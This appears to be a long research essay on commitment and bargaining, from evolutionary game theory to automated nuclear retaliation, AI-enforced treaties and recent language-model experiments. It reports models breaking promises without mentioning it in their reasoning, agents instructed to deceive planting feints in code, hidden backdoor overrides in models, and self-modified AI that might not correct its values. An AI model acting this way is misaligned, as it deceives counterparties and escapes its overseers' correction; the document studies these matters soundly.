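Abreu and Gul take the number of stubborn agents as given. Whether such agents last depends on how well they do compared with everyone else. One can model this with a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play the division game and can tell immediately whether a partner is stubborn or flexible. Traits whose owners earn more become more common, because those owners have more offspring or others copy them.

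If a share *s* of the population is stubborn, a stubborn agent earns 80(1−*s*) on average, since it gets 80 from flexible partners and nothing from stubborn ones. A flexible agent earns 50(1−*s*) + 20*s*. The first stubborn agent in a flexible population earns 80 while the others earn about 50, so stubbornness spreads. The two kinds earn the same when *s* is 0.6. Above that, stubborn agents meet each other so often that they earn less than flexible ones, and their share shrinks back to 60 percent.

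The same share ends up bound when two sides decide simultaneously whether to commit, but here nobody has to decide. Everyone, stubborn or flexible, now earns 32 on average, compared with 50 if all were flexible. The average falls throughout the process because 100 units are lost whenever two stubborn agents meet. Stubbornness can therefore spread even though it leaves both stubborn and flexible agents poorer.

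Greedier demands lower the average payoff more. If stubborn agents demand a fraction α of the total, their share of the population settles at 2α − 1, and the average payoff is 2α(1−α) of the total. When they demand 60 units out of 100, 20 percent of the population ends up stubborn and the average payoff is 48, while a demand for 90 leads to 80 percent and an average of 18.

#### Fairness as a stubborn demand

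In a population that has settled at 60 percent greedy agents, an agent that insisted on 90 would get it from the flexible 40 percent and earn an average of 36, so greed would escalate. An agent that insisted on an equal split would average only 20. But enough such agents could prevent greed from getting started, because greedy agents get nothing from them. If more than half the population insisted on an equal split and the rest were flexible, even an agent that demanded everything would average less than 50. Just over 37.5 percent would be enough to stop agents that demand 80.

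In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) models bargaining between agents that can recognise each other's strategies. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. When the amount is uncertain enough, flexible agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains fail. Flexible agents presumably survive because they can adjust when the total turns out to be small, whereas an agent that insists on a fixed sum gets nothing if the total is too small to meet its demand.

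An equal split can break down when some agents are flexible. Flexible agents benefit when stubborn agents who insist on half keep greedy ones in check, but they give in to greedy demands themselves. When there are no greedy agents, flexible agents earn exactly as much as those who insist on half, so chance alone can reduce the number who insist until greedy demands become profitable again. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds. The agents copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. When every available strategy was stubborn, nearly everyone soon demanded half and continued to do so. When Dawid and Dermietzel added a flexible strategy, there were repeated periods of disagreement and unequal demands.

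Flexibility may also take effort, since an agent has to study its partner and work out a reply. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, found that if this effort lowers rational players' payoffs even slightly, a population cannot be stable without some agents who follow fixed rules. This helps explain where Abreu and Gul's stubborn minority might come from. It doesn't show that the minority must be large or greedy, and the model restricts which kinds of stubborn agents can coexist.

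### Whether others can see it

In Frank's example, Smith had to know about Jones's temper, and the population calculation assumed that everyone could recognise stubbornness. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, a way to study what happens to preferences under such conditions. In this approach, people act on their preferences, but the material results of their actions determine which preferences spread. Güth (1995) used it in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* to explain why people retaliate after the harm is done. Retaliation can't undo the harm, but a disposition to retaliate can make a person more successful overall because it gives others a reason to treat them better.

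Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, applied the approach to people who overvalue their own side of a bargain. Psychologists have observed such biases, including the tendency to want more for an object one owns than one would pay to acquire it. A biased bargainer may benefit if the other side can see the bias and adjusts to it. Heifetz and Segev found that, for an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

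A disposition affects its owner's payoff both through the owner's behaviour and through the way others respond. According to Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), dispositions that depart from material self-interest survive in almost every game where others can respond to them. A slight bias barely reduces its owner's payoff directly, because a choice close to the best one is nearly as good, but its effect on how others behave can be much larger.

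These results depend on whether agents can observe each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if they cannot, and must be efficient if preferences are fully visible. For outcomes in which agents don't randomize, these conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent.

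The efficiency result is compatible with the wasteful population that earns 32 because Dekel and his co-authors allow many more kinds of agent. Suppose a new type insists on 80 against everyone else but splits evenly with its own kind. It does as well against outsiders as the other stubborn agents do, but it gets 50 when it meets its own kind, while they get nothing when they meet each other, so it spreads. When preferences are visible, wasteful stubbornness can therefore arise in a population with two types but disappear in one with more. The new type must recognise its own kind reliably, though, because a greedy agent that could pass for one of them could easily exploit its willingness to split evenly.

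*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that tough behaviour also survives in a two-stage game in which both sides make demands, even though it may waste almost all the surplus. In the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse, selection removes all toughness unless the proposer can directly observe the responder's commitment to refuse low offers. Whether selection favours stubborn agents therefore depends on the bargaining procedure as well as on whether commitments are visible, so one cannot infer from the simple division game that it will favour them everywhere.

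### Extortion in repeated dealings

The division game is played once, but many rivals deal with each other repeatedly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. With standard payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Many theorists assumed that no simple strategy in this game could control how an adaptive opponent's score compared with its own. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some can. One of their "extortion" strategies ensures that the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the other player's. It does this by cooperating with a probability that depends only on the previous round:

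| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the other player 1.91. The other player can lower the extortioner's score by defecting, but it then gives up its own gains. A player who cares only about its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully and accept the smaller share. This resembles what happens to a flexible side in the division game, except that the extortioner applies pressure through its pattern of play, without having to announce a demand.

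When two such extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both end up with 1. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013) studied how this affects extortion in evolving populations. In reasonably large populations, extortioners can help cooperation get started by displacing players who always defect, but they do not last. In very small ones, where beating one particular rival matters more, they persist. They also do well in contests between two separate populations. There, the population that evolves more slowly benefits, because its slowness works like a commitment and the faster population has to adapt to it.

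People give in to extortion less readily than the adaptive player in the theory. Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014) had volunteers play against extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did. Many people refused to cooperate fully with an extortionate program, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the program's by more.

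### Would selection favour stubborn actors with advanced AI?

The evolutionary models describe large populations that bargain many times, but only a handful of states, companies or AI systems might control the most advanced AI. If they settle the main questions in a few bargains, there may be no time for a trait to spread or die out. Two stubborn actors could also meet in the first bargain, and their losses would not average out over later ones.

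Having few actors can nevertheless make stubbornness more tempting. Suppose five actors each play the division game once with every other actor. If three are stubborn, the stubborn actors average 40 per deal and the flexible ones 27.5. A flexible actor that only wants to earn more will stay flexible, because becoming the fourth stubborn actor would reduce its average to 20. But a flexible actor that copies whoever is ahead will switch, and then all five will average 20. Competition for rank thus leads a small group to waste more than self-interest does, which fits what Hilbe and his colleagues found about extortion in small populations.

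AI systems also differ from evolved creatures because developers design their values. A developer can foresee the waste and build an AI that splits evenly with any system that would do the same. But a developer who tests an AI only against flexible partners will find that stubbornness earns 80 and flexibility 50. Companies that copy successful designs could then spread the trait just as evolution would, without anyone intending it.

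The developer could also build in a fixed response instead of a value. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds agents hard-wired to take a particular action to the usual evolutionary models, and agents whose values take others' payoffs into account are then no longer the only stable kind. The older predictions return when the model penalizes complexity, because agents must then limit complexity both within one kind of decision and across many. A fixed response is simple for one situation, but a value can guide behaviour in many, so a general-purpose AI seems more likely to be stubborn because of its values than because it has a separate rule for each negotiation.

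#### Fanaticism

Human politics offers some evidence about how extreme stubbornness affects bargaining. The 2026 essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It argues that fanatics' threats are more credible than other people's, which gives fanatics more bargaining power. For example, a threat to start a world war would be easier to believe from a hateful fanatic than from the prime minister of a liberal democracy. The essay suggests that this advantage may persist after AGI arrives.

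Fanatics' promises, by contrast, are less credible, because their enemies know that fanatics think them deserving of punishment. Nazi Germany, for instance, invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after the two signed a non-aggression pact. Doubt about their promises weakens fanatics' threats too, since an enemy that fully believes a threat of war may still refuse a deal it doesn't expect the fanatic to keep. Suppose B can give A the 80 units it demands and keep 20, or resist and save 10. If A might later take the remaining 20 as well, B should give way only if it thinks A is more than 50 percent likely to keep its word.

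Actors can also stay stubborn after it stops benefiting them. According to the essay, Imperial Japan fought on after losing its navy and air force, and surrendered only after the second atomic bomb. North Korea has gained more from its threats, which help deter stronger powers from intervening. But they have not made it prosperous, and South Koreans are more than 20 times richer than North Koreans.

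Fanatics have trouble forming coalitions, which limits what they can gain. Different fanatical movements usually regard each other as enemies, and they despise the moderates who might otherwise join them. Liberal democracies form lasting alliances more easily and, according to the essay, account for about 75 percent of world GDP. The three authoritarian states it classifies as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) account for about 0.5 percent. Fanatics also tend to reject inconvenient evidence, which slows their science, although the Soviet Union managed to build nuclear weapons by letting practical reasoning prevail where it needed results.

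The essay concludes that fanatics will probably not win outright but might keep a small part of the world permanently. That would be a kind of mixed population, though produced by a different mechanism from the one in the division game. Even if fanatical regimes bargain badly, they could survive because AI helps them suppress opposition and defence takes fewer resources than attack. The essay supports the claim of a bargaining advantage with examples and plausible intuitions, but it does not compare what fanatical and moderate governments obtained in similar disputes.

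Critics of the essay thought it looked for danger in too few places. One cited the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with Western encouragement, as a sign that confident mainstream ideologies can also lead to mass violence. Another warned that concern for the very long-term future could itself produce fanatics, because almost unlimited stakes seem to justify any means. If they are right, an AI developer or government could become just as rigid in bargaining while thinking of itself as moderate.

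Firm values do not always have this effect. The essay distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, and gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but remained open to evidence and sought allies across racial lines. Such an actor can refuse an unfair demand without giving everyone else a reason to unite against it.

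## Whether AI would make threats and promises more binding

A flexible actor can gain a stubborn actor's advantage by handing the decision to something that will not yield. Human agents are imperfect for this because a rival can bribe, frighten or persuade them. A machine that follows fixed instructions seems to lack that weakness, but it helps only if the rival believes it will follow them and it works as intended.

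### Automated retaliation

The simplest way to make a threat binding is to give an AI system the power to carry it out. Suppose A gives a system control of its missiles and instructs it to fire if B crosses a certain line. This fixes A's response to one particular act in advance. B can no longer escape punishment by pointing out that retaliation would be pointless, because A no longer makes the decision. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), computers don't take into account that using nuclear weapons would be irrational or ruinous unless somebody programs them to.

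That is truer of a simple trigger than of a modern AI agent. An agent that can weigh ambiguous evidence and spot deception has learned a great deal about human aims, and it might conclude, as a person would, that firing helps nobody. Its developers would have to remove its reluctance to fire without damaging its other judgment. If B suspects they failed, the threat becomes much less credible.

B can check the device only indirectly. A can demonstrate it or announce it publicly, and B's spies may find evidence of it. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that A is very unlikely to share the source code, because B might discover a weakness. A also has a reason to lie about having the device if automation brings an advantage. They think B would find the claim easier to believe if A's government were losing a war or distrusted its own army.

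However, B does not have to be certain that the commitment is real to give way. Suppose A says that a machine holds it to a demand for 80 units in the division game. B gets 20 by giving way. If B holds out, it gets 50 if A is bluffing and nothing if the machine is real, so it should give way only if it thinks the claim is more than 60 percent likely to be true. If B would lose 1,000 units by defying a real machine, a 3 percent chance that the claim is true is enough. But A may not need a machine to make that threat work, since B may already see a 3 percent chance that A's leader would carry it out anyway.

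The main danger is a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system registered five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and reported a false alarm. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes Horowitz's worry that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine, or that there might be no officer in that position. It also describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated fire warning without corroboration. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and later remembered corroborating evidence that had never existed. More training may not solve the problem, because countries have never attacked each other with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to rely on simulated attacks.

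Even a small chance of a misfire can outweigh the gain from binding. If A would lose 10,000 units in a misfire, a machine that gets A 80 units instead of 50 is worthwhile only when that chance is below about 0.3 percent.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for retaliation called Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", in case an American attack killed its leaders before they could respond. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it. In Thompson's account, it worked as follows:

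1. A high official switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could, and no further signs of attack appeared for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down.
4. If it could not, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
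5. If that person decided to launch, command rockets took off and radioed orders to the surviving missiles.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a successful test of Perimeter's last steps in November 1984, when a command rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards Kamchatka. Blair describes the people in the bunker as a small team who only had to carry out certain mechanical procedures. Yarynich stressed that they *could* launch, and so could also refuse. When Thompson asked what he would have done, Yarynich did not know. Perimeter therefore left a person able to stop it, but that person would have been a soldier trained to follow a checklist, with every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country.

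Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a version without this person ever existed. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected their accounts for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on General Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". Korobushin had told Hines and Mishulovich, in *Summary of Interview*, that a working system could launch everything without anyone pushing a button, though it would be switched on only in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that another general said the Soviets stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. If insiders who were free to talk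 could not agree on how the system worked, an enemy would have had little hope of finding out during a crisis.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, partly because they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. This meant it could not deter the United States, but Thompson's sources said its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Those leaders expected to have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the impact of American missiles. If they knew that retaliation was assured, they could wait to see whether the warning was real. Like Ulysses's ropes, Perimeter was meant to guard its makers against their own later judgment, although it removed the reason for a hasty launch rather than the ability to order one. In an interview with KPBS (2009), Thompson said he thought Perimeter had made the world safer overall.

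Two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have proposed an AI-based counterpart to Perimeter. They argue in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave a president too little time to decide. Field notes that their system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack and would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It would therefore lack one of Perimeter's main safeguards, since sensors can confirm an explosion at home much more easily than a distant launch.

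### Testing automated threats on politicians and the public

Nobody has observed a government using an automated nuclear threat to win a concession. In *Delegating Destruction*, published in the journal *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to estimate how people might respond to such a threat.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's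 order. In the automated version, they also learned that the system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, each of whom read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It dropped the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override, and also dropped the matching statement about Putin from the other version. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

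| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance that Russia launches if NATO crosses the line** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| **Estimated chance of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

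In the first study, 20 percent of readers of the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of readers of the human-controlled one. In each group, between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these, possibly because a nuclear threat of either kind had already pushed opinions close to their limits.

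MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, so greater belief in the threat does not seem to explain why more of them backed down when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer controlled the launch, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. With only 117 MPs, the 9-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

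An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), included a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at 34.3 percent after that warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit human-controlled threat and 39.1 percent after the automated one. Making the threat explicit raised their estimate more than automating it did.

These experiments show that some people would yield more readily to an automated threat if they knew it was real. But the scenario confirmed that the threat was real, so the experiments do not show that a government could convince its rival of this. A rival that had to rely on its own uncertain intelligence would probably respond less strongly.

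Governments may also prefer to keep control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that leaders generally want to stay free to decide whether to escalate. It argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

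### Constitutions and treaties enforced by AI

The parties to a constitution or treaty could also use AI to guarantee their promises. They could give an AI system control over weapons, police robots or essential computers, and instruct it to refuse any order that breaks the agreed text. This would bind whoever held power, including the people who wrote it. A ruler today can break a constitution if enough soldiers and officials obey. If AI systems did those jobs, they could all refuse together, and the ruler could not win them over with money or promotions.

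Before relying on such a system, an opposition party or foreign government would have to inspect the AI and also find out who could retrain or disconnect it, and whether the ruler had other forces that could act without it. Testing the AI's behaviour would help, but the cases that matter most, such as an attempted coup, are rare and hard to stage convincingly.

Constitutions and treaties also contain terms whose meaning people dispute, and an AI enforcing them might apply those terms in a way that none of the parties intended. If one party can amend the text or decide what it means, that party in effect controls the enforcer, so a ruler who cannot break the rules would try to control their interpretation.

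One safeguard is to let the AI that enforces commitments accept any change that all the parties agree to. Promises would still be secure, because their beneficiaries could refuse a change, but many threats would lose their force, because carrying them out would hurt both sides. Suppose the AI holds A to a demand for 80 of 100 units, and both sides get nothing if B refuses. Once B refuses, both would rather tell the AI to divide the units equally. B can foresee this, so B has no reason to accept 20.

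### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit computer programs instead of choosing their moves directly. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

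Submitting this program is a conditional commitment to cooperate if the other player submits it too, and to defect otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit it get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so two selfish players can cooperate even if they play only once.

The method does not determine which agreement the players reach. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the division game, that minimum is 20 units. Programs could therefore sustain an equal split, a split of 80 for A and 20 for B, or a wasteful arrangement in which both sides bind themselves at random and expect 32 each. If one side can publish its program first and refuse to change it, the players are again in a race to commit.

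Checking for identical code is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically will fail the test if one contains an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a more tolerant design. The program cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The small chance of skipping the simulation prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

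Both designs assume that each side can see the code that will run and work out what it will do. This is much harder for modern AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set during training. Engineers cannot read these weights as they would a few lines of code. They can copy the weights exactly and simulate the system, but a simulation shows only what the system does in the situations simulated, and a capable system might recognise the simulation and behave differently. Sharing the weights would also let the rival copy the system or look for its weaknesses.

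### Self-modification

An AI system might bind itself by altering its own values or code, as the AGIs in Kokotajlo's example do when they decide to punish bullies. Like the temper that protects Jones's briefcase, the change could cover situations that nobody foresaw. But the AI system would choose this change, whereas Jones cannot choose his temper.

Jones also cannot restore an earlier version of himself, but an AI system or its developer could save a copy before the change and bring it back when the commitment became too burdensome. The developer could also retrain the altered system. The modification may therefore bind the system without binding the company or government that owns it. To trust the commitment, B would need to know that nobody can alter the system or replace it with an earlier copy, but A can hardly prove that no such copy exists.

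The modification might also produce the wrong values. A system that tries to become firm about one demand could become rigid about everything, or firm about something slightly different. With its new values, it might not try to correct the mistake.

### A jointly built enforcer

Rivals could avoid some of these problems by jointly building an AI system to enforce a compromise, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest. Both sides could agree on the training data, watch the training and test the result. They could record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which would reveal any later change. If each side guarded part of the hardware, neither could replace the system alone. They could also keep their other AI systems private, because only the jointly built one would need inspection.

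One side might still hide an override in the system. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can build in a secret way to change its outputs, and no practical amount of testing will reveal it. Joint supervision of the training makes this harder, but a side with much less technical skill might not notice its partner doing it. Supervision also would not catch an error that both sides shared, such as relying on a training method that did not work.

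The handover would also be risky. Until the enforcer can resist both sides, the stronger side could seize it, and after that neither side could correct it by force. Rivals might accept these risks if they gained enough from sharing power.

### Does AI make binding easier?

AI makes it easier to build a system that acts without further human approval. But a credible commitment also requires that the builder give the system the intended goal, and that a rival be able to verify that the system in use is the one it inspected and has no secret override.

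Small doubts about each of these add up. Suppose B thinks each is 80 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, and that A will settle for half if any of them fails. B then thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that A is bound. B should accept 20 units only if that chance is at least 60 percent, so it refuses. If B is 90 percent sure of each, the chance is 73 percent and B accepts.

The system in use may be the hardest thing to verify. A fingerprint can identify the file that B's inspectors examined, but it does not prove that the same file controls A's missiles. To check that, B would need monitoring equipment inside A's command system, which A would have good reason to refuse. AI might help if the two sides put an inspecting AI in a sealed facility, let it examine both sides' systems, and allowed it to report only whether they meet the agreed terms. Both sides would have to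 trust the inspector, though it could be simpler than the systems it inspects.

The machine's errors must also be survivable, which conflicts with ruling out overrides. A person who can stop a mistaken launch can also stop an intended one, so this safeguard for A gives B a reason to doubt A's threat. The Soviets apparently compromised by putting officers in Perimeter's bunker. In a treaty about money, the parties could accept a machine that is harder to override, because they could repay whatever it wrongly took.

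Promises often require more trust than threats. Suppose B can keep its weapons and expect 40 units, or disarm in return for A's promise of an equal split. If B disarms, it gets 50 units if A keeps its word and nothing if A doesn't, so B should disarm only if it is more than 80 percent sure that A will keep its word. The AI system that B thought 73 percent likely to be genuine would then convince B to yield to a threat but not to accept a promise. If AI systems can act alone before rivals can verify them well, these systems may strengthen coercion sooner than cooperation.

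## What AI models and AI developers do with commitments today

Researchers have begun to study how language models threaten, promise and bargain, though no state has yet given an AI system a treaty to enforce. The companies that build the models have also made commitments, and at least one has withdrawn a central commitment.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how they would respond to a threat that a machine would carry out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats made by language models. He had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

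Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do and could add a conditional threat, but neither statement was binding. On later turns, the rival could compare the announcement with the model's action and judge how far to trust the next announcement.

Threats usually failed. Payne counted 285 threats in which a model stated what it would do if its rival took some step. The rival backed off on the next turn after 27 percent of them and held its level or escalated after the rest. When a model used nuclear weapons, its rival backed off only 4 times in 28. No model picked any of the eight options that gave something up. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting lines, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions.

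In the division game, a binding demand for 80 units is worthwhile only if the rate is above 62.5 percent, and 27 percent is far below that. But the comparison is rough, because Payne's models could always choose not to carry out a threat, and the model that threatened most often usually didn't carry its threats out. Except in the first two rows, the table leaves out games that models played against copies of themselves.

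| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions close to the announced one** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Conditional threats made** | 34 | 241 | 10 |
| **Games won without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Games won with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

A rival's past behaviour is useful evidence of what it will do, but doesn't bind it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint, and its rivals learned that they could safely keep escalating. When the game ended on a fixed turn, GPT-5.2 was willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid certain defeat. In one such game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random-accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced, and had predicted a conventional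 offensive. Claude's record was also misleading, because it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation but went further than announced 70 percent of the time at middle levels.

The rules of the game probably account for some of the models' toughness. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game, so backing off alone meant losing territory. The briefings also discouraged backing off. In one scenario, the models read that looking weak would set off a cascade of defections among their allies, and in another that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. A model that refused to concede may simply have been following its instructions. The 27 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often models backed off when nobody had threatened them.

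Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it, but the evidence is thin. Two copies of Claude, which opponents mostly found credible, reached the nuclear options on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which Payne rates as equally credible, played a different scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two copies of Gemini, the least credible model, reached the nuclear options on turn 1. One game per pairing is too few to separate the effect of credibility from the effects of the model and the scenario. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Developers have since released much more capable models.

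### Promises that nothing enforces

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether nine models would keep public promises when breaking them carried no penalty. It used six standard games with three to five players. In one game, each player may catch up to five fish from a shared lake, which collapses if the total catch is too high. The model sees every player's promised catch, including its own, and then privately decides how many fish to take.

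Across all the games, the models broke their promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two options, they broke it more than 70 percent of the time when they could profit by doing so. Shi and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind each broken promise, and found that most of the nine models usually broke promises without mentioning it.

These figures overstate how often the models cheated anyone. If three players have all promised to volunteer for a task that needs only one of them, a player that withdraws is better off, and the group loses nothing. The experimenters also assigned the promises instead of letting the models choose them. Shi and colleagues think a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own, but people tend to feel more bound by what they have said themselves, and the same may be true of models. The models also played each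 game only once, so breaking a promise could not hurt them later. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends the design to repeated games, where a broken promise can affect later rounds.

A purely self-interested player has no reason to keep its word in a single game with no penalties, and the models behaved much as that theory predicts. In the earlier disarmament example, B needed to be more than 80 percent sure that A would keep its promise. If A behaved like these models, B could not be nearly that sure unless something other than A's word made A comply.

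An agent can also fail to keep a promise because it was never able to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this case from ordinary promise-breaking. For instance, an AI agent that has no memory between conversations cannot keep a promise to check on something next week, even if it intends to. Anyone relying on such an agent has to know what it can do in its current deployment as well as what it intends.

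### Agents that read each other's programs

Tennenholtz proposed dealing with untrustworthy promises by letting each side read the program that would carry out the other's promises. Early attempts to do this went badly. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), writing programs that could analyse other programs was so hard that the top finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code.

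Some language models can predict fairly accurately how a program will behave by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

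Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could study its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive put feints into their code, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

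This suggests that AI agents could make conditional promises to each other in code and check them fairly well. But the reading test covered only how a program treats a partner that always cooperates, and a wary partner would want to know much more. The agents also replaced their programs every ten rounds, so no commitment lasted longer than that. Skill at reading short programs also doesn't extend to reading an agent's weights.

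### Would models bind themselves too readily?

In these experiments, researchers decided how firmly each agent could commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether models, given the choice, would make or recommend irreversible commitments without considering better alternatives. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out a plan for testing this. The worry is that a hasty commitment could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

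In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

The Center plans to test whether a model suggests a commitment like this or goes along with a user who asks for one. It also plans to check whether a model facing a high-stakes decision commits without first investigating alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so. Other possible failures are misunderstanding the alternatives and being too confident about questions that experts still dispute. DiGiovanni plans to begin with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. Later tests could use richer simulations, including Payne's.

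Scoring the answers is difficult because binding oneself early is sometimes the right move. The Center therefore wants to find unambiguous mistakes, and does not try to measure or change how tough a model is in general. DiGiovanni thinks such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much current models' behaviour reveals about future models.

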